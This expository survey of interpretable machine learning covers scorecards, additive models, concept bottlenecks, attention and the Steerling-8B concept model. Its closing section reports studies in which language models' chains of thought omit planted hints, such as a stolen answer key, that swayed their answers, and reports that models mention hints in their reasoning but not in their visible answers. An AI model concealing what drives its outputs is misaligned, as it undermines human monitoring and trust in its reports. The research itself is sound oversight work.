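A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. The card converts a score of $s$ to a risk of $1/(1+e^{1-s})$, so it is a logistic regression with whole-number coefficients. The program RiskSLIM chose the lines and points by minimising the prediction error on past cases plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each line. According to Rudin, rounding the coefficients of an ordinary regression tends to give a less accurate card.

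In a rule list, the first rule that fits a person decides the case. A program called CORELS learned a rule list from Florida data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. To keep lists short, CORELS adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each rule, so if $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the training error by at least one percentage point.

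A decision tree sends each case through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. The usual programs build the tree by choosing the best test at each step, which can miss a very simple tree. Suppose people default when exactly one of two independent conditions holds, and each condition holds half the time. Neither condition predicts default on its own, so neither looks useful as a first test, but a tree that tests both would predict perfectly. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that trees got their reputation for mediocre accuracy from CART, a 1984 program that works this way. Newer programs search for the best small tree as a whole and finish within seconds or minutes, even on large datasets.

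A decision tree can still be misread, because the path to a decision may include conditions that didn't affect it. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a delinquency or high utilisation, and its tree tests for delinquency first. An applicant with high utilisation and no delinquency follows the path "no delinquency, high utilisation", but she would have been refused with or without a delinquency. *No silver bullet* argues that even interpretable models must be explained, and points out that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition.

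### Additive models

A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the heights:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, $g$ converts a probability to log-odds. A linear model is the special case where every curve is a straight line, which is often too crude. For example, the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off.

Here are three invented curves for a lender, simplified to three steps each, with $\beta_0=-2$.

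| Feature | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | below 30%: −0.6 | 30–70%: 0.1 | above 70%: 0.8 |
| Years of credit history | under 2: 0.7 | 2–8: 0 | over 8: −0.5 |
| Recent inquiries | none: −0.4 | one or two: 0.2 | three or more: 0.9 |

An applicant with 80% utilisation, five years of history and three inquiries scores $-2+0.8+0+0.9=-0.3$, which corresponds to a 43% chance of default. If she cut her utilisation to 20%, her score would fall to −1.7 and her chance of default to 15%. The same cut lowers anyone's log-odds by 1.4, but the change in probability depends on their starting score. Someone with a ten-year history and no inquiries would go from 11% to 3%.

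A list of these contributions meets the agreement condition exactly, whether the applicant changes one feature or all three. But three separate curves can't represent the joint penalty in the earlier loan example, where a short history and high utilisation added 4 only when they occurred together. If the four combinations are equally common, the best additive fit gives 3 to people with both problems, 1 to people with one and −1 to people with neither, instead of the correct 4, 0 and 0. Adding a term $f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$ for the pair fixes this, and a reader can view the term as a coloured grid.

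The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a modern version from Microsoft Research. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how it works:

1. Fit a shallow tree to the model's current errors using only one feature, and add the result to that feature's curve.
2. Do the same for the next feature, and keep cycling through them all.
3. Detect pairs of features that matter jointly and add terms for them.
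4. Repeat on different subsamples of the data and average the curves.

The program stores the curves as lookup tables, so a prediction is a sum of table entries. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) identifies a weakness in step 3. The program looks for pairs that reduce the errors left after the single curves, so it may give low priority to two biomarkers that are uninformative separately but predictive together.

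### Asthma and pneumonia

In the best-known success of additive models, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals wanted such predictions to help decide whom they could safely treat at home. The model's asthma term was negative, so a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk.

The pattern was real because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The asthma term accurately showed what the model had learned and matched the records, but it was a badly misleading guide to who needed treatment. A hospital that used the model to choose patients for home treatment would have denied patients with asthma the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

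Testing the model on held-out patients wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the ones with asthma had also received intensive care, so the asthma term made the predictions more accurate. Doctors could see the fault because asthma had its own term, with a sign they could read, and they knew that asthma is dangerous. In the 1990s, a project on the same data had trained a neural network that was more accurate than the alternatives. The researchers decided not to use it on patients because a rule-learning program had found the asthma pattern, and they couldn't tell what similar patterns the network contained.

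A post-hoc method might well have caught this too. Rudin discusses a network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the type of machine, and concedes that an explained black box would have revealed it. The additive model's clearer advantage is that doctors can then set the asthma term to zero and know exactly what they have changed. Deleting the column and retraining is riskier, because another column, such as a prescription for an inhaler, could pick up the same effect. None of this helps when a curve is wrong but looks reasonable.

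### The argument against explaining black boxes

In a 2018 paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of black boxes with explanations attached. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be an equivalent model and could replace it. So every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, and a reader usually can't tell where. If a simple stand-in agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%.

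This argument is strong against explanations of a whole model but weaker against those that cover very little of its behavior, such as a counterfactual. An auditor who wants to know how the bank treats everyone has more reason to insist on a readable model than an applicant who only wants to know what would get her the loan.

A stand-in that copies a model's outputs almost perfectly may still use different features from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may be a nonlinear function of age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, and that a linear stand-in can't show whether COMPAS itself depends on race.

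Rudin also points out that COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. She adds that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current offence, and that some judges may not know this. The CORELS list needs only age, prior offences and, optionally, sex, and its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS on data from one Florida county. But Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Much of the problem here is secrecy, and a company could keep a scorecard secret too.

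Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This seems easier to defend, since it would produce evidence on the most disputed point, whether interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes.

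### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be less interpretable to be more accurate. For tabular data, the comparison between EBMs and boosted trees such as LightGBM and XGBoost mostly supports her. The figures below are AUCs that Liyanage and Thayasivam take from the EBM software's documentation. An AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

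| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

Developers have an interest in such tables favoring their own method, but Krishnamoorthy, who was promoting a rival to EBMs, also found EBMs accurate. Across 24 real datasets and 16 artificial ones, the rival's average AUC was within 0.014 of that of boosted trees, and EBMs did slightly better than the rival.

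Boosted trees are no longer the best competitor, though. TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on many tables, can make predictions on a new table without further training. In *TabArena* (2025), Erickson, Purucker and colleagues compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, and the second version of TabPFN won by a large margin on the 33 that were small enough for it. Two of these researchers helped develop TabPFN, but others also report an advantage for such models. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets and XGBoost 0.828. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) compares such models directly with EBMs at predicting numbers. The EBMs used pair terms that a program had extracted from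 foundation models, and they beat XGBoost but still lost to TabPFN.

So a bank that chooses an EBM probably loses very little accuracy compared with boosted trees, and perhaps two to four correct decisions in every hundred compared with the best black box. Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks hadn't made a dent in many noisy problems "because they can't" now looks too strong for tabular data, although these averages mix noisy and clean datasets, and the gains may come mostly from the clean ones.

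Comparisons on a fixed dataset can also understate the value of readability. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records that went back to the 1880s. Switching algorithms changed accuracy by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy more. This is Rudin's account of her own project, but the same could plausibly happen wherever the data are messy and experts are available.

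Readable models have lagged much further behind on images, language and raw signals such as sound. A curve for one pixel's brightness means nothing to a person and is little use for prediction, since moving a cat slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels. According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, there is no known way to make large language models interpretable by design. Some researchers instead build networks with a readable final stage, such as concept models. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that many interesting problems in genomics and medicine are beyond intrinsically explainable algorithms. It cites the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

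### Exact but misleading

Suppose two columns always hold the same value $x$, and the log-odds of default rise by $2x$. An additive model could use the curves $2x$ and $0$, or $x$ and $x$, or $3x$ and $-x$. All three give the same prediction for every real person, but someone who reads the third will conclude that the second column lowers risk. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes age in both years and days. EBM training cycles through the features in small steps, so it tends to produce curves close to the second version, which gets the direction right but makes each column look half as important as it would alone. A surprising curve is a reason to check which other columns carry the same information before drawing conclusions from it.

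Size also limits how readable a model is. A full tree of depth 20 has 1,048,576 leaves, and reading one per second would take twelve days. The tree is still exact, and any one decision involves at most 20 tests, so an applicant might understand her own refusal even though no auditor could read the whole tree. Rudin similarly argues that a lender with hundreds of rules, each sufficient for refusal, need only show an applicant one that applies to her. EBMs can also become unwieldy, since 30 features have 435 possible pairs. Krishnamoorthy's model caps the number of parts and needed roughly 14 to 28 times fewer than boosted trees.

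Readable models also depend on readable inputs. Rudin's claim about accuracy applies to data with "meaningful features" after preprocessing, and much of the difficulty can move into that preprocessing. A scorecard line that gives two points for a low credit bureau score is easy to read, but it explains little if the bureau's score comes from a black box. The card-fraud dataset in the table above is an extreme case. To protect customers, its publishers replaced most of the original columns with unnamed mathematical mixtures of them. An EBM's curves for these mixtures are exact, but an investigator can learn almost nothing about fraud from them.

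### Many equally good models

Even a short model with clear inputs may be one of many that fit the data about equally well. The Rashomon set makes this precise. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ and a tolerance $\theta$, it is

$$\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\hat{L}(f)\le\hat{L}(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

where $\hat L$ is the error on the training data and $\hat f$ is the best model in the class. With $\theta=0.01$, it contains every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best. The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect after Kurosawa's film, in which four people describe the same crimes differently.

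Suppose two scorecards are each right about 80% of applicants, but one relies on utilisation and the other on inquiries. If a bank uses the second, an explanation of that card tells a refused applicant what she needs to know. It doesn't show an economist that inquiries predict default better than utilisation does, or a regulator that the bank needs to use inquiries at all. *VAR* (2025) reports that programs can now list the whole Rashomon set for decision trees and additive models, so an analyst can check whether a feature matters in all the good models or only in some. Listing the whole set isn't feasible for most other model classes, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes, so analysts have to sample it or search it for models with a particular property, such as being less discriminatory.

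Rudin sees the variety of equally accurate models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. But a bank could instead pick the one that looks best to a regulator. Setting requirements in advance would reduce that risk. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) build an additive model that uses few features and smooth curves, some of which can only rise or only fall. They report that it predicted better than the alternatives in most of their comparisons.

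Defenders of readable models also use the Rashomon set to argue that simple, accurate models should be common, because if many models are accurate, some are probably simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove a version of this, assuming that every good complex model has a simple one close to it and that similar models have similar errors. Under these assumptions, a Rashomon set with room for more distinct models must contain a larger number of simple ones.

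The argument depends mainly on the first assumption. If simple models were scattered at random among complex ones, and 1% of all models were accurate, 459 simple models would give a 99% chance that at least one was accurate. But when Semenova, Rudin and Parr estimated the share of accurate models among trees of depth seven, even the "large" values were around $10^{-37}$ per cent. At that rate, the same chance would require about $5\times10^{39}$ simple models, so the argument needs simple models to be placed far better than at random.

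Semenova, Rudin and Parr found that across 38 datasets, five algorithms, including logistic regression and CART, tended to perform similarly when a larger share of models was accurate. They call this evidence for their hypothesis, though not proof. "Similar" meant within about five percentage points, which is more than the gap between TabPFN and boosted trees.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why this happens with data about people. Whether someone defaults depends partly on events that no form records, so the outcomes are noisy. This noise makes complex models do worse on new data than on their training data, so analysts choose simpler ones. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the tree depth that performed best in validation fell.

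Noise in the outcomes also narrows the measured accuracy gap between simple and complex models. Suppose a complex model is wrong about 10% of cases and a simple one about 12%. If 20% of the outcomes then flip at random, the error rates become 26% and 27.2%, and the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2. If the flips are real chance events, choosing the simple model now means giving up less accuracy. If they are clerical errors in the records, the simple model is still wrong about two more people in every hundred, but the difference is harder to detect. Images have much less of this noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, which may be part of why complex networks improve accuracy so much there.

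Semenova, Rudin and Parr recommend a quick check before anyone spends months on a scorecard: run several standard algorithms, because similar results from all of them suggest that a search for a simple model will succeed. The comparison should now include a newer model like TabPFN, since older algorithms alone might not reveal accuracy that the scorecard would lose.

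## Concept bottlenecks, prototypes and attention

A neural network can convert the pixels of an X-ray, which a scorecard can't use directly, into entries a person can understand. A simple formula can then add up those entries. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built networks this way in *Concept Bottleneck Models*.

### Named concepts between input and output

A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first scores an input on a list of concepts, which are properties that people can name, and the second predicts the answer from those scores alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might be "bone spur" and "narrowed joint", each scored from 0 to 1, and the predicted severity of arthritis might be twice the first score plus the second.

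The training data need human labels $c$ for the concepts as well as the right answer $y$. If $\phi$ is the first stage and $\psi$ the second, training minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}(\psi(\phi(x)),y)+\lambda\,L_{\text{concept}}(\phi(x),c)$$

The first loss penalises wrong answers, the second penalises concept scores that differ from the labels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

An expert can also correct a concept's score by hand. A knee that scores 0.9 for bone spur and 0.2 for narrowing gets a severity of 2. If a doctor sees that the "spur" is a shadow and sets its score to 0, the severity falls to 0.2. A doctor might spot the same mistake in a heatmap, but a heatmap has no concept score to correct.

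The main drawback is that the list of concepts may omit something the answer depends on. Some designs therefore let other information reach the output without passing through the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that such models can do much worse when they have to rely on the concepts alone.

### When the label leaves something out

Suppose an employer's model scores CVs, and one of its concepts is "sports". Human labellers give this concept a 1 for any CV that mentions a sport. The trained network gives it 0.9 for men who play football and 0.7 for women who do, and the second stage multiplies this number by 10.

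| CV | "Sports" variable | Contribution to score | Fall in score when the variable is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man who plays football | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Woman who plays football | 0.7 | 7 | 7 |

The contributions exactly predict the effect of removing the variable, so they meet the agreement condition with a tolerance of zero. But someone who reads "sports: 7" will think the woman lost two points for being less sporty, when she lost them for being a woman. Training can produce this gap between 0.9 and 0.7 if past hiring favoured men, because the gap then improves the predictions and adds little to the concept loss.

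Researchers call this leakage. Madsen and colleagues, who gave the "sports" example, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if its variables help produce the output and the explanation meets the agreement and validity conditions. It is semantically faithful if the labels accurately describe the variables and the labelled variables account for enough of the output. The CV model's explanation is causally faithful, and checking its arithmetic would not reveal the problem with its label.

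Leakage also interferes with correcting concepts by hand. Replacing a predicted concept with its true value removes any information beyond the label that the second stage was using. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that this can make the model less accurate. The paper measures leakage by surplus accuracy. If the best possible predictor would be right 80% of the time given the true concepts, and the model is right 85% of the time, the extra five points must come from information that isn't in the labels.

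### Measuring and reducing leakage

A more common measure is concept-task leakage, which *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines as

$$\text{leakage}_i=\frac{\max\{I(m_i;y)-I(c_i;y),\;0\}}{H(y)}$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is how much learning the true concept $c_i$, or the model's version of it, $m_i$, reduces that uncertainty. If the true concept removes half the uncertainty and the model's version removes three quarters, the leakage is 0.25. Inter-concept leakage is a similar comparison between pairs of concepts.

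*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both measures for four designs, each from a single training run.

| Design | What it changes | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | The original, with one number per concept | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | Uses a vector for each concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | Uses a probability distribution for each concept | 0.108 | 0.041 |
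| ECBM | Predicts the answer from the image | 0.002 | 0.000 |

A vector can hold more unlabelled information than a single number. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise warns that CEMs, which researchers introduced to recover lost accuracy, may be less interpretable than the original concept bottleneck models. In the last row, ECBM's leakage score is near zero because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the answer. Choosing a model by its leakage score can therefore mislead, because a low score is reassuring only when the model's predictions depend on its concepts.

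The simplest remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it to the second stage. In the CV example, both footballers would then get 10 points. Rounding doesn't remove leakage completely, because the network's mistakes can still carry information, for example if it tends to miss sports on women's CVs.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) goes further and averages the second stage's answers over definite combinations of concept values. It also tests for leakage by giving each training image the concept labels of another image and retraining the model. The labels are then unrelated to the picture or the answer, so a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance, which is 10% on a dataset with ten classes. The new model showed no sign of leakage, while the existing LF-CBM leaked strongly because its second stage uses class information in continuous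 concept scores.

A long list of concepts makes leakage easier. Three different weighted sums of three numbers are usually enough to recover all three, even with random weights. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that, similarly, a concept layer with about as many random concepts as the network has internal dimensions can preserve everything needed to separate the classes. High accuracy with hundreds of concepts is therefore weak evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest. The paper proposes splitting the task into a tree of smaller decisions, each using a few concepts. With 20 decisions, preserving everything needed to separate the classes would take roughly 20 times as many random concepts.

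### Prototypes

Prototype networks replace the names with pictures. The explanation for a bird's classification is that this part of the photograph looks like that part of a training photograph. The steps are:

1. Convert each region of the image into a vector.
2. Measure its distance from each of a set of learned vectors, the prototypes, and turn small distances into high similarity scores.
3. Keep each prototype's highest score anywhere in the image.
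4. Combine these scores to choose the class.

During training, the program sets each prototype equal to the vector of a real training patch, so that it can show that patch to the user. (Some models for reading X-rays also work from patches.)

The similarity scores produce the output, but the picture is a kind of label and can mislead in the same way as "sports". If the vectors record colour and ignore shape, a red beak and a red berry have a distance of zero, and the network scores them as a perfect match. Someone who sees two beaks side by side may conclude that the network recognises beaks, when it only responds to red.

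*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) challenges the assumption that image patches with similar vectors also look similar to people. In its experiments, deliberately crafted noise and even ordinary JPEG compression could make the similarity scores misleading. In *This looks like what?* (2025), a bird classifier gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to pairs of patches that people may find quite different. The paper calls this gap between vector similarity and visual similarity unresolved.

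More recent work has made the pictures look more alike. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports that visual similarity improved by an average of 17% over the best earlier method across five datasets. It measured similarity automatically and acknowledges that human judgments would be better. Even if people agreed that every pair looked alike, they wouldn't know whether the network had matched the colour, the texture or the outline.

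### The dispute over attention

Many language networks contain attention layers, which combine the vectors $v_i$ of different words into a weighted average, $\sum_i a_iv_i$. The weights $a_i$ are positive and add up to 1. They are easy to display as a heatmap over the text, and researchers often presented them as an explanation of which words mattered.

An attention weight correctly shows how much of a word's vector goes into the average, but not how much the word influences the output. Suppose the vectors are single numbers and a negative total means a bad review. If "the" has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, and "dull" has a weight of 0.1 and a value of −20, the total is −2, all of it from "dull", the word with the smaller weight. If two words have the same value, swapping their weights doesn't change the total.

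In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of networks that classify text and answer questions. The weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace could also construct a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They concluded that attention heatmaps shouldn't be taken as the reason for a prediction.

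Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the second experiment was too easy. It altered the attention weights separately for each input while holding the rest of the network fixed, even though the two had been trained together. They instead trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention. When they gave the weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context, the original weights were more useful than the new networks' weights, so training had put some information into them. They also found that equal weights worked about as well as learned ones on some datasets, so attention could hardly explain much there.

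Both sides were partly right, and much of the disagreement was about what an explanation has to do. Other weights can give the same output, so a reader can't treat the actual weights as the only possible account, though they may still describe this network correctly. For someone who wants to know which words mattered, the weak correlation between attention weights and the effect of deleting words seems more damaging. The sensible position is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Attention weights may be a good guide for one model and task and a poor one for another, so someone has to check by changing the words. Attention weights in large language models need particular care, because after several layers the vector at one word's position also contains information from other words.

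### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B is the largest attempt so far to build named concepts into a language model. Guide Labs, a company that develops such models, released the model's weights in February 2026. Plant and Guo (2026) announced in *Introducing Clarity* that the company's own product runs on the model. Steerling-8B has about eight billion parameters and generates text by filling in blocks of masked tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

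Nobody could label over a trillion tokens by hand, so Madsen and colleagues automated the work. A language model tagged 44 million passages, and a program grouped about 14 million distinct tags into 33,732 concepts. Most of the concepts were topics, but some covered tone or references to demographic groups. A smaller model then labelled the full training text.

Just before the output, the network has an internal state $h$ of 4,096 numbers. The concept layer writes it as

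$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

where $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, $\hat u$ is the same for about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model found for itself, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The final step is linear, so the score of any possible next token splits exactly into contributions from these parts. For the token "goal", a score of 6 might consist of 3 from "football", 2 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the remainder.

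The parts add up exactly even if the concept scores are wrong, because the program calculates the remainder as $\varepsilon=h-\hat k-\hat u$. If a faulty concept detector had assigned 30 to "football", the remainder would have been −26, and the total would still be 6. Madsen and colleagues state that $\bar h$ always equals $h$, so the layer doesn't restrict what reaches the output. Removing "football" lowers the score by 3 only if the remainder stays the same.

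An earlier design, described by Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, had no remainder and passed only the two sums to the output. Madsen and colleagues tried this on a smaller model, and its accuracy at picking sensible endings for short passages fell from about 36% to 31%. They kept the remainder but randomly suppressed it during training, to push the model to rely on concepts. There is some evidence that this worked. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that performance on several benchmarks changed only slightly when researchers dropped the remainder from the finished model.

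Madsen and colleagues also measure how much of each prediction comes from concepts, by dividing the absolute sizes of the two concept sums' contributions by the absolute sizes of all three. The share was 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. This figure has two weaknesses:

- It combines named and unnamed concepts. It would be 88% if named concepts contributed 78 and unnamed ones 10, or the other way round.
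- Contributions can cancel. With +10 from named concepts, −9 from unnamed ones and +1 from the remainder, the share is 95%, yet the remainder supplies half of the final score of 2.

Guide Labs has since named some of the unnamed concepts, such as British spelling and the word "you" in six languages (*Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, 2026). These names describe variables that training had already produced, so they need the same checks as any post-hoc explanation, as do names for the features that sparse autoencoders extract from ordinary models.

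### How well the labels fit

The strongest evidence from human studies concerns the concept library. Madsen and colleagues showed people lists of words typical of passages with a given concept. Across 100 concepts, people said the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and said they didn't in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, people rated possible names without knowing where they came from. The automatically generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50.

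This shows that the names usually fit the passages, but not that Steerling's variables respond to what the names describe, because the word lists came from the labelled text rather than the model. In a test of the variables themselves, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens its variable promotes most, and the base model averaged 3.77 out of 5. A "sports" variable that also carried information about gender could still score very well, since its top tokens might all be about sport.

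Madsen and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by feeding the output stage the assigned concept labels, instead of the model's own concept scores, for much of training. This kept the model from benefiting by hiding information in those scores. In a small trial that phased this out early, the rating of the names stalled near 2.6 instead of reaching about 3.7, so training evidently does push the model towards leakage. The final model also uses at most 32 named concepts at a time, which helps. But it has more than eight times as many named concepts as internal dimensions, so the length of the list does nothing to prevent leakage. None of the four interpretability metrics compares the information in a variable with the information in its label.

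### What the concept layer costs

Madsen and colleagues tested whether concepts make a model weaker by training ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models of many sizes, with and without the concept layer. They conclude that the layer weakens a model by a small, fixed amount at every scale. In their experiments, all four interpretability metrics improved with more computation. Their fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72.

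That is a fairly good prediction, since Steerling used about 250 times as much computation as the largest runs behind the curve. It is weaker evidence about how much the concept layer reduces performance. The layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling, so it handicaps small models more. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes concept models' improvement with scale look too steep. They also describe the comparison as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets they list span a factor of only about 50. A more direct test would be an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the layer, but they don't report one.

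Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation averaged 57.8% (calculated from the published figures). Steerling's average was about 11% lower in relative terms, close to the "within approximately 10%" that Madsen and colleagues report. The best of the six, OLMo 2, scored 67.3%. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, with Steerling at 33.6% and five comparable models averaging 45.4%. Steerling also had less training, different data and a different architecture, so these gaps can't show how much the concepts themselves reduced accuracy.

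### Changing a concept to change the text

Steering is a more direct test of whether a concept affects what the model writes. The researchers add a concept's vector to the network's internal state and check whether the concept appears in the text. On a scale from 0 to 2, steering raised the concept's presence in the pretrained model's text from 0.03 to 1.07, compared with 0.91 when the researchers put the concept in the prompt instead. But steering produced worse prose than prompting, and about a third of the concepts never activated at any strength the researchers tried. Further training that included steering raised the score to 1.25 and improved the prose somewhat.

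Many of these variables can therefore influence the text, but changing them won't necessarily fix a wrong answer. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) replaced Steerling's concept scores with chosen values as part of a wider study, and concluded that methods of this kind couldn't correct language models' errors.

Steering can't show whether a label is complete either. Adding a "sports" vector might produce text about sport even if the variable also responded to gender. Anyone with the released weights could test for that by swapping men's names and pronouns for women's in match reports and checking whether the "sports" score changes.

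## Language models' stated reasoning and internal activity

Most language models have no concept layer like Steerling's, but many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model can use this text because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. To multiply 47 by 86, for example, it can write down 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add the two results. But the text may leave out something that affected the answer or include steps that had no effect.

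### Planting a hint

Researchers often test for omissions by planting a misleading hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, when B is wrong.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to B.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If the answer switches to B and the reasoning mentions only chemistry, the reasoning omits what changed the answer. Step 3 isn't perfect, because almost any change to a prompt can flip an answer, sometimes to B by chance.

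*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method of testing models with hints in the question to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that cues such as an expert's suggested answer swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them. Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning instead, cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and found that the answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%.

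Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. He used 498 questions from two tests of academic knowledge and ran each model on every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints. The five hints that added text to the prompt changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the runs with those hints. The sixth moved the wrong answer to position A, and Young left it out of the main scoring because it added no text for a judge to look for.

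He scored the 10,276 cases in two ways. The first method searches the reasoning for phrases such as "answer key database" and counts any match as an acknowledgement of the hint. If it finds none, three language models vote on whether the reasoning depends on the hint to reach its answer. The second method uses one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to make that judgement in every case.

| Hint in the prompt | Phrases, then three judges | Sonnet alone |
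|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from a stolen key | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Reasoning about the professor hint scores highest for faithfulness by the first method, but only one hint scores lower by the second. The ranking of the 12 models also changes with the method. Qwen3.5-27B is first by the first method, with 98.9%, and seventh by the second, with 68.3%.

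Much of this gap probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor and then argues for B on other grounds. A phrase search counts such reasoning as faithful, but Sonnet can count it as unfaithful because the text presents the professor's opinion as irrelevant when the experiment suggests that the opinion changed the answer. Sonnet's stricter standard is better for someone who wants to know why the model chose B, though the phrase search may be enough for a monitor that only needs to flag the use of a stolen key.

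Nobody labelled a sample of these cases by hand, so neither 82.6% nor 69.7% is established as the true rate. A companion analysis, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports a third figure, 74.4%, from the phrase search alone. For DeepSeek-R1, published figures include 39%, 74.8% and 94.8%. Young notes that his hints were more explicit than Anthropic's and that the model may have changed in the meantime, so differences in scoring explain only part of that range. Comparing faithfulness percentages from different studies is therefore a poor way to choose a model.

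### What reaches the visible answer

Reasoning models write their chain of thought separately from the answer, and users may see only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched each text for keywords connected with each hint. The analysis covers 10,506 cases from the same data, with the sixth hint included. The keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

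The table sets those results beside Sonnet's scores for the reasoning.

| Model | Sonnet: reasoning is faithful | Keywords in the reasoning but not the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 92.5% |
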